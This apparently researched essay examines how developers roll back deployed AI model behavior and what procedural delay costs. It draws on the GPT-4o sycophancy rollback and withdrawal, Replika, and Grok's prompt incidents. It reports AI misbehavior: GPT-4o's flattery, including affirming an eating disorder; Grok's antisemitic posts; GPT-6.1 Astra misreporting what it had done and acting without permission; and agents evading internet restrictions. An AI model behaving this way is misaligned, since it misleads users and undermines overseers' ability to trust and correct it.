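# Rapid rollback of deployed AI model behavior and the cost of procedural delay

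## How a deployed model's behavior is changed, and how fast

The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on servers that their developers control, and the developers keep changing them after release. Most of these changes are meant as improvements, but some are meant to repair a model that has started to flatter people, insult them or help with things it should refuse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in the spring of 2025, so such a fault can reach a very large number of people. The simplest repair is a rollback, in which the developer returns users to an earlier version of the model, its instructions or the software around it.

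A correction is sometimes ready within hours, and someone then has to decide whether to release it at once or put it through the review that changes to the model normally get. Users remain exposed to the harmful behavior during a review, but skipping it lets a handful of employees change overnight what a system used by millions will and won't do. The stakes depend on which part of the system is changed, and on whether the change restores the model's intended behavior or alters what that behavior is meant to be.

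### The layers of change

The specification, the written statement of how a model should behave, is the top layer. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose an edit, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. An edit doesn't affect the model people are using until training catches up, and OpenAI usually aims to keep the text zero to three months ahead of its models. That makes the specification the slowest layer. It also has the widest reach, since a badly worded sentence can shape models that nobody has trained yet. Even after training, models follow the text imperfectly. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the much later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

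Below the document are the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. To change them, OpenAI trains a base model on examples of good answers, then runs reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The process combines several scores, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the result depends on how much each counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got five major updates of this kind in roughly its first year, about one every ten weeks. Each combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. Retraining can change a model deeply, but its effects are hard to control. OpenAI's early assessment of the update it withdrew in April 2025 was that changes that looked good individually may have combined to cause the sycophancy. A newly trained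 fix carries the same risk and needs new testing. Restoring the old weights avoids both problems, so an emergency fix at this layer is nearly always a rollback.

The system prompt is far quicker to change. It consists of instructions in ordinary language that the developer places before every conversation, and a new version needs no training. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night, before it began restoring the old weights. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*; the earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Readers can easily see what such an edit was supposed to do, but its actual effect is harder to predict.

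In April 2026, Anthropic found that a prompt instruction about length had made Claude Code, its programming tool, worse at programming. The company's newest model was wordy, so staff had added two sentences capping most final answers at 100 words and the text between actions at 25. Several weeks of internal testing showed no problem with the instruction. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

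Safety classifiers are smaller, separate models that check a deployed model's requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately tunes them to block some requests that are probably innocent, a "safety margin" that makes them more likely to catch dangerous ones. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier and had it ready within about three weeks. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocking works against instructions for a cyberattack, but it doesn't suit a fault such as being too eager to please, because most of the model's answers would need to be rewritten.

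The last layer is access. O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, studied how developers could respond to dangers they discover after release, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the five kinds of response they defined:

- restrictions on particular users
- limits on how often people can use the model
- removal of a capability or feature
- bans on particular uses
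- shutdown of the whole model

Shutdown can take hours. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reported that an order had arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order concerned only foreign nationals, but the company had to disable two models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Shutdown requires no diagnosis of the fault, but it removes every legitimate use along with the harmful one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* adds that shutting down or changing the underlying model prevents researchers from reproducing results they obtained with the old version.

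Behavior also comes from outside these layers, especially in agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with software tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent's configuration as six components: the model, the prompt, the stored memory, the tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the constraints on all of these. A change to any of the other five can alter what the agent does without changing the model's weights, so restoring only the model may not undo it.

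### What a rollback needs

To roll back a model, the developer must have kept the earlier version's prompt and tools as well as its weights. Running the old weights with a new prompt and new tools creates a combination that possibly nobody has tested.

To roll back a model, a company needs somewhere to run the old version. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes an arrangement called blue-green deployment, in which a company maintains two identical environments and puts each new release on the idle one. If the release fails, the company sends its traffic back to the other environment, and the rollback is nearly instantaneous. Running both environments doubles the infrastructure, which is a serious expense for large models. A rollback may also have to cover several platforms. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* lists three types of hardware on which the company runs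 Claude, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and customers reach it through two outside cloud services as well as directly. A rollback of Claude has to work on all of them. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return GPT-4o to its previous version, which it attributed to the need to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

Compatibility is the easiest requirement to miss. In AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri gives the example of a new version of a program that starts compressing the data it saves, which the old version can't read. The engineers then can't safely roll back, even though both versions work as designed. His remedy is to split the change into two phases. In the first, every server learns to read the new format while still writing the old one. The engineers wait some days, check that every server has taken the change, and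 only then let the servers write the new format. They can reverse either phase, but not both together once new-format data exists. Amazon's engineers also rehearse rollbacks by deploying to about half of a test fleet, then to all of it, and then rolling the whole fleet back, watching for errors at each stage.

Restoring a language model's earlier weights does not clean up the notes about users that a faulty version stored in memory. The older model may be able to read those notes and be influenced by them. OpenAI saw cases in which user memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Connected tools can also interfere with a rollback if the new version came with permissions or data formats that the old one doesn't support.

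There is little evidence on how often rollbacks of AI systems fail, but *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured it for robots in simulation. Before activating a new skill, their software checked whether existing planners could still call it, whether existing rules still constrained it, whether its behavior had drifted, and whether recovery would still work. When behavior went wrong after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases, so about one attempt in five failed even though the designers had planned for rollback from the start. The figure is weak evidence about chatbots. Qin and colleagues argue that standard release methods, such as blue-green deployment, suit web services that keep no memory of past interactions, and that machines acting in the world need more.

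A rollback can't undo some effects of a model's behavior. If an agent has sent an email or paid an invoice, restoring an earlier configuration doesn't reverse either action. Lonkar makes the same point about irreversible external actions in general. Other people may also keep copies of a published image. If a developer has released a model's weights for download, it can't replace the copies on other people's machines, and O'Brien and colleagues note that corrections work only while the model remains under the developer's control. In all these cases, speed matters much more before the harm spreads than afterwards.

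### Restoration and amendment

A restoration returns a model's behavior to what the specification already requires, or to a version that has already passed review, while an amendment changes what the specification requires. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model something at odds with the Model Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behavior (a restoration) or the Spec (an amendment) until they agree.

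A developer can use the same layer, such as the system prompt, either to restore the behavior a specification requires or to amend the specification in substance. Suppose a specification says that a model should answer adults' questions about medicine doses and give the emergency number first if someone describes an overdose. After an update, the model stops giving the number, and the developer adds a line to the system prompt to bring it back. This change is a restoration. If the developer instead responds to an alarming newspaper story by adding a line that makes the model refuse every question about doses, the change is an amendment in substance, even if nobody edits the specification, because adults no longer get the answers it entitles them to.

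The phrase "extra care" produces a borderline case. The model tells a self-described student the maximum dose of a painkiller, and the developer then makes it refuse dose questions from anyone who mentions school. This change may enforce what the phrase always meant, or it may be a new rule that also applies to teachers.

In the United States, the makers of many kinds of medical device must submit a notification, called a 510(k), and get clearance before selling a significantly changed version. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a nonbinding guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration, says that a software change which only returns a device to its most recently cleared specification likely needs no new submission, though the maker must still assess the change's effects. If the fix involves rewriting missing, ambiguous or conflicting requirements,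 it probably doesn't qualify as a return to specification, and the maker must consider further questions about risk and performance. By that reasoning, the fix for the student would not be presumed exempt from a new submission. This seems the right default for AI models too, because the person who wants to ship a fix often also decides whether to call it a return to specification.

Some changes are clearly restorations. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section against the flattery GPT-4o was showing, so removing that flattery was a restoration under either part of the definition. Other cases are harder to classify. If a model already departs from its specification in more than a tenth of tests, someone who wants a particular change can often find a passage that the current behavior violates and present the change as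 a repair. The specification may also describe behavior that no released model has ever shown, because its writers were working a few months ahead, and "restoring" that behavior means launching something new. FDA also addresses this case. Before a maker adds a feature that was in the cleared specification but had not yet been built, FDA asks for an analysis of its impact.

### Four parts of the time to correction

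Companies commonly require sign-off, meaning that a named person or body must approve a change before it takes effect. Procedural delay is the time a ready correction must wait because a rule requires notice, review, a vote or sign-off. A break-glass exception is a rule made in advance that lets named people skip normal approval in an emergency, within limits and with review afterwards.

It's easy to blame procedure for any slow repair. To test that, it helps to divide the time between the start of the harm and its end into four parts:

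1. Detection: the developer learns that something is wrong and finds out what.
2. Decision: it settles on whether to act, and how, and gets the correction ready.
3. Approval: the correction is ready and waits for permission.
4. Execution: the correction reaches users.

Of the time it takes to change a deployed model's behavior, only the part spent on approval is procedural delay. The parts can overlap. For example, OpenAI put a new prompt in place as a stopgap and then spent a day moving users back to the old weights.

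Claude Code had three faults in the spring of 2026, and each took time to fix for a different reason. Anthropic shipped the instruction about length on April 16 and removed it by April 20. Nearly all of that time went to detecting the problem, because by Anthropic's account it reverted the instruction as soon as a test showed the drop. A second fault was a bug in the surrounding software. From March 26, it kept deleting the model's record of its own reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, two unrelated experiments hid the symptoms from staff, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic released the fix on April 10.

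The third fault lasted longest, at 34 days, and was the easiest to explain. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking Claude did before answering, to make it faster. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to notice, but most people left it unchanged. It reversed the change on April 7, after spending much of that time deciding what to do. Anthropic mentions no wait for approval in any of the three cases, and a break-glass exception would probably not have ended any of them sooner.

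Execution also takes time, even after a change is approved. Brooker (2022), writing about software in general, points out that releasing a change to a few machines or customers at a time limits how many people a fault reaches, though it doesn't make a fault less likely. This works only if enough time passes between steps for problems to appear. A correction is itself a change and can also go wrong. After its three faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", or periods of observation, for any change that might make Claude less capable. If a company applies such a rule to an urgent fix that is otherwise ready, the required wait before release is procedural delay by the definition above, even though engineers are using the time to look for faults.

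## GPT-4o: the April 2025 rollback and the August 2025 withdrawal

OpenAI made two sudden changes to GPT-4o in 2025. In April it withdrew an update that had made the model flatter people. In August it removed the model from ChatGPT, then brought it back within days because users protested. OpenAI needed no outside permission for either change, so it could decide for itself how quickly to act.

### Five days in April

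OpenAI began releasing the faulty update on Thursday, April 24, and finished by the end of Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday, OpenAI says, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old version back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to follow later that day. Some of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users spent up to five days with a version that OpenAI considered defective.

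Detection took up most of those five days, and better monitoring could have shortened it by days. More than three days passed between the start of the release and the new prompt. The decision apparently took hours, and restoring the weights took a day. OpenAI reports no wait for approval, and no regulator or other outside body had to agree, so an emergency rule that let staff skip sign-off would have saved little or no time.

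The time OpenAI took to detect the fault is hard to separate from the time it took to decide to act on it. By Saturday, April 26, The Decoder had reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the new version "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people) and that a fix was coming. Altman therefore knew about the flattery at least a day before the prompt changed. In the log's entry for April 28, he was still describing several fixes spread over the week, not a withdrawal. OpenAI may have first meant to adjust the new version and chosen a rollback only once it understood how bad the problem was. If so, it spent part of the weekend deciding what to do.

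In the stopgap prompt, OpenAI told the model to be warm but honest, to be direct, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". In Willison's comparison of the leaked prompts, these lines replace an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI at first blamed the old prompt for the problem and called the new one an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt long before the problem appeared.

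A prompt could have only a limited effect on the model's sycophancy. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in the weights and nobody can simply switch it off. In a Reddit Q&A after the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said that system prompts are too blunt to control something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully (VentureBeat, 2025).

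OpenAI could also restore the old weights without knowing which part of the update was to blame, because the rollback removed all of it. This meant losing changes people might have wanted to keep, such as better answers in science and mathematics.

### How the model learned to flatter

For the April update, OpenAI added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

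An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose someone describes a bad business plan and the model produces two answers, one honest and one gushing. The honest answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 from the score based on thumbs, while the gushing one gets 6 and 8. If thumbs count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.4. If they count for half, the gushing answer wins by 7 to 6.5. Above 40%, training makes the gushing answer more likely, even though the main signal still scores the honest one higher and nobody has asked for flattery.

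OpenAI thinks changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data may also have contributed. It gave no figures for the rewards or their relative weights, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

Some of the resulting answers were absurd. When one user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift, GPT-4o called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Other answers were worse. VentureBeat describes a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and whom GPT-4o praised for clarity and self-trust, and another who posted what looked like GPT-4o endorsing terrorist ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. GPT-4o complied, writing, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

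Several of these people were joking or testing the model. Their screenshots are good evidence of what it would have told someone in real trouble, but don't show how many such people asked or what they did next. ChatGPT had so many users that some were presumably serious. OpenAI conceded that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, and that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

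### Why sign-off failed before the launch

OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. Automated tests measured the model's personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff did what they called "vibe checks", talking with the model to judge how it felt to use. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and habits.

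The automated tests looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No test measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but neither had become part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mainly worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the good results and decided to launch.

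Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the vibe checks. It was clearly a mistake in hindsight, and OpenAI agrees. But the testers hadn't identified sycophancy, and a company that stopped every release that made a tester vaguely uneasy would release very little. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, which is needed to judge the decision fairly.

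The A/B test had a more basic flaw. It counted thumbs-up clicks, which also raised the new training reward. A model trained to please users will do well on such a test even if it misleads them. This overlap between the reward and the test probably explains much of the failure, though OpenAI says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

If OpenAI's rules had required every change to the model, including a rollback, to win an A/B test first, the flattering version might well have beaten the older one, since the people who had tried it liked it. This is a guess, because nobody ran that comparison. Still, an approval process based on a bad measure can delay a correction for the same reason that it failed to catch the fault.

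### What the rollback restored

The rollback restored the intended behavior, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The prompt change asked for honesty, as the Spec does, but it also replaced an instruction to match the user's tone, even though that instruction hadn't caused the sycophancy. People who liked the tone matching may have lost it unnecessarily.

Returning to a reviewed version doesn't guarantee that the model meets its specification. OpenAI's staff had been worrying about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update, and the worries continued after the rollback. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collects several signs of this:

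- When OpenAI described GPT-5, it listed fewer "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" than with GPT-4o as an improvement.
- In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.
- In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as "roon", called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon. He later deleted the post.

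Outside critics had similar complaints. TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-4o modelini yeniden emekli etti*, a Turkish news report from February 2026, mentions researchers who found that the model tended to affirm users instead of telling them the truth. It also mentions lawsuits claiming that GPT-4o could reinforce harmful or delusional beliefs.

This evidence is indirect. OpenAI had a commercial reason to praise GPT-5 at its predecessor's expense, the employee's post gives only one person's opinion, and an allegation in a lawsuit isn't a finding. There is also no comparison of the restored and withdrawn versions on the same test. Taken together, the evidence still makes it likely that the rollback removed the excess flattery of April and left a milder form in place.

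Outsiders would now struggle to settle the matter. Until February 2026, OpenAI let programmers use the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o through its API, the interface that lets other software call a model. According to Wu, the most recent frozen copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI still offers dates from November 2024, five months before the faulty update.

### The promise to block launches

OpenAI's May 2, 2025 account said the company would change its process to require explicit approval of a model's behavior before each launch. Hallucination (made-up facts), deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a release, as other safety risks already could. OpenAI committed to stopping launches over indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, try some versions on volunteers first, and tell users about updates, including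 subtle ones.

These measures add sign-off before a release but don't slow a rollback, and OpenAI announced no new approval step for emergency repairs. Adding caution before release seems sensible, since the April fault came from releasing the update too readily, not from difficulty withdrawing it.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model due for release in October, because of how it behaved. The model wrote better than its predecessor and gave up less easily on hard tasks. But according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), it had become worse in two respects: it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head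 of safety systems, told the newspaper that keeping a model within its authorized task had to be traded off against keeping it from giving up. She also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

The 2025 promise may have influenced the Astra decision, but this is an inference. OpenAI had said that deception was among the problems that could block a launch, and this time good results elsewhere didn't outweigh bad behavior. However, Jain's published remarks don't mention the promise, and OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Agents built on its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. The week before, OpenAI had also halted training of its most powerful models after an agent got around restrictions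 on its internet access. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports OpenAI's position that the Astra decision was separate from that pause.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covered the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so customers got their upgrade between two and seven weeks later than planned, a modest delay. In the meantime they kept the model they already had, which GPT-4o's users could not do when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025.

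### The model's removal in August

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it made the new model the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days.

Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others had practical objections. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business wrote that losing it "without prior notice is a huge blow". OpenAI had promised in May to tell users about updates, but it hadn't promised to warn them before withdrawing a model.

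Altman acknowledged the complaints, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an older option within days. Mint's *End of the road for GPT-4o and GPT-5* (2026) attributes the return to feedback from paying subscribers, some of whom relied on the model for brainstorming and preferred its conversational style. OpenAI could correct the problem quickly because angry users exposed it almost immediately and the company still had a working copy of the model.

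OpenAI could have run both models side by side for a few weeks, since it apparently saw no urgent danger in GPT-4o. It presented GPT-5 mainly as a better product, and it would hardly have brought GPT-4o back within days if it had thought the model too dangerous to offer. A serious safety concern could have justified the removal despite the protests, because if GPT-4o encouraged emotional dependence, the people most upset to lose it may have been the ones it was harming.

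### Harm to people who relied on a model

Lai studied the August protest using 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from August 6 to 14. Two researchers read every post and sorted them into ten categories. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Nearly six in ten posts fitted none of the categories.

Lai also asked why some users' disappointment became a demand for rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The figure was 51.6% among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these. People who complained about losing a choice were not significantly more likely to express grief by writing about lost friends or betrayal. These are correlations in public posts,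 so they can't prove that an option to keep the old model would have prevented the anger. If the pattern holds up, though, such an option would ease people's sense of being pushed around more than their grief.

The posts came from 381 accounts, and people who felt nothing had no reason to write, so the study can't estimate how common reliance on GPT-4o was, only describe what it looked like. Similar reactions appeared elsewhere. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked for a way to choose the earlier model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) includes a Reddit user who called GPT-5 a disaster, then found the older models in the settings and felt that the world was "semi-acceptable again".

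An earlier safety correction probably had worse effects. Many users of Replika, an AI companion app, treat their companion as a romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks but also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, including adults who had paid for it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes companions that returned users' affection one day and answered "let's change the subject" the next. Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

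De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in the user community from before and after the change, and found more mourning and more signs of poor mental health afterwards. In a separate survey of 101 users, respondents felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. The researchers recruited them from Reddit forums about the app, so they were probably more devoted than the average user. The comparison of posts is better evidence that the change itself did harm, but it also covers only people who chose to post.

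*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) recounts a comparison of Reddit posts which found that Replika's change also upset users more than the arrival of GPT-5 did. Both updates caused a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often said that their companion's personality was gone entirely. This difference fits how people use the two products, since they go to Replika for a relationship and mostly go to ChatGPT for other things. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote of the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

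On March 24, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika's owner let people who had signed up before February 1 return to their old companions, but didn't offer this to new users. This protected people who already relied on the old behavior without encouraging others to start. The order applied only in Italy, so the company could have done this from the start for adults elsewhere.

The April rollback of GPT-4o was also abrupt, and some users lost a version they had enjoyed. Jang said they liked its outgoing, emoji-filled style, especially for brainstorming. But they had known that version for five days at most, while the model OpenAI removed in August had been part of some people's work and private lives for over a year. De Freitas and colleagues argue that a consistent personality allows trust and emotional bonds to form, and that takes time. So a quick rollback does less damage of this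 kind than a late one. If OpenAI had kept the flattering version until the summer, many more people would have grown attached to the flattery, and removing it would have hurt them more.

### Two weeks' notice

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It had announced the date on January 29, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only about 0.1% of daily users still chose GPT-4o, and that it had used the feedback from August to give its newer models a warmer personality and adjustable styles.

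Users disputed what the 0.1% meant. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* reports one user's objection that use had fallen only because OpenAI had made another model the default and put GPT-4o behind a paywall. If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, even 0.1% of them would be 100,000 people. The figure also measures only how many people chose the model, not how much it mattered to them.

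Advance notice of the February retirement didn't calm the protest. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the retirement, exceeding its highest level in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning. The comparison isn't a fair test of whether notice helps, because by February the campaign was organized and the removal was final. The notice did give people time to move their work elsewhere.

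Wu also used a language model to classify what the posts asked for. Of the 27,560 that made a clear demand, 42% wanted to keep or regain access to GPT-4o, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, and about 12% wanted a fairer transition, including reasonable notice and adequate replacements. These shares are provisional because Wu has so far checked the reliability of the coding only for people's reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, and not for their demands. They suggest that a developer could meet some of the objections without keeping an old model running forever.

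Programmers who use GPT-4o through the API have had longer to prepare. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gave them the date on October 20, about twelve weeks ahead. OpenAI can give that much notice because it can choose when to retire an aging model. Giving two weeks' notice of the April rollback would have left the flattering version in use for those two weeks.

*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal by some campaigners, dated October 7, 2026, that OpenAI should publish the weights of GPT-4o once it has retired the model. OpenAI wouldn't have to disclose its training data or methods, or pay to keep the model running, and people who depend on GPT-4o could use it for as long as they liked. But OpenAI couldn't correct the published copies if someone found another serious fault.

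## Grok: harmful prompt changes in 2025 and a slow fix in January 2026

Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. People can use Grok privately in an app or on a website. Anyone can also tag Grok's account under a post on X, and it replies publicly. A fault in the X version therefore reaches people who never asked Grok for anything, but it is also hard to hide.

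xAI can change how the account behaves by editing its system prompt, which takes minutes, while OpenAI needed a day to restore GPT-4o's old weights. In 2025 quick changes to Grok's instructions twice did harm before xAI reversed them. In January 2026 the company had quick ways to stop a much larger harm, and for more than a week it didn't use them.

### May 2025: an edit that skipped review

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had made the change believing it would help, that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). One employee could apparently alter what a public chatbot said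 about the company's owner, and xAI learned of the change from outsiders.

On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt for Grok's X account to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim without good evidence, in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that violated its internal policies and core values. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI then restored the previous prompt.

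xAI gave the time at which the change began but not the time at which it ended. It also didn't name the person responsible, publish the text of the edit or explain how anyone could bypass the review. VentureBeat couldn't tell whether the edit was a political stunt, an employee's protest or a failed experiment. Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa himself, and a writer for Rolling Stone asked Grok whether he was the culprit. The bot answered that the boss wouldn't need to sneak around. That reply is no evidence either way, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt.

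xAI announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone could see each change and comment on it.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI promised to tighten a review rule it already had. A review that staff can skip restrains only people willing to follow the rules, so the release software has to block unreviewed edits, for instance by requiring a second person's approval. xAI didn't say whether its new checks work that way.

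xAI also didn't say whether the monitoring team may change the prompt without review. If the team also needs review, the stricter checks delay repairs as well as sabotage. If it doesn't, xAI has created an emergency exception without disclosing its limits.

### July 2025: old instructions return

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend, the company edited the published prompt to instruct Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. On Tuesday, July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

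xAI blamed something other than the weekend edit. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it had updated some code "upstream" of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday. The update accidentally brought back instructions that the company had stopped using. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and "reflect that in your response", and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Engineers identified these lines by experiment, including ablations, in which they removed parts of the instructions and watched what changed. They concluded that the lines had made Grok echo whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech.

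The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, so the shutdown came at about 3 p.m. on Tuesday. xAI says it observed the bad replies that morning and began investigating immediately. If it meant morning in California, at least three hours passed before the shutdown. xAI could have switched off the replies without knowing which lines were at fault. Staff probably spent those hours looking for the cause, or deciding what to do, while the bot kept posting.

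Outsiders can check part of xAI's explanation because the company had been publishing the prompt since May. The weekend edit had been in place for at least a day before the worst posts appeared, so it probably wasn't enough to cause them by itself, which favors xAI's account. But xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt on Tuesday evening, according to a news report carried by techyes, so staff presumably suspected it at the time. The accident may also have done more damage because staff had just deliberately added a line that pushed Grok in the same direction as the old instructions. xAI hasn't published a test of the old lines without the new one, which would settle the matter.

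Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This is consistent with the instruction to match a post's tone, and some users did bait the bot. But it doesn't explain every case, since Engadget reports that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without such prompting.

In *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, The Decoder called the company's explanation a flimsy excuse and blamed Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. xAI's next steps give this reading some support. Its revised prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims, but only if Grok had empirical evidence for them and not just anecdotes. The Decoder later reported that xAI had removed the permission from the prompt for Grok 3, the model behind the posts, but included it in the prompt for Grok 4, released on July 9. Apparently the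 company still wanted Grok to be politically incorrect within limits, and regarded the antisemitic posts as a failure to enforce those limits.

The weekend edit was in effect an amendment, and nothing suggests that the people who made it lacked the authority. By xAI's account, the Monday update amounted to an accidental, partial rollback, and the harm came from combining old instructions with a newer system. xAI doesn't say whether those instructions had caused trouble when they were in regular use.

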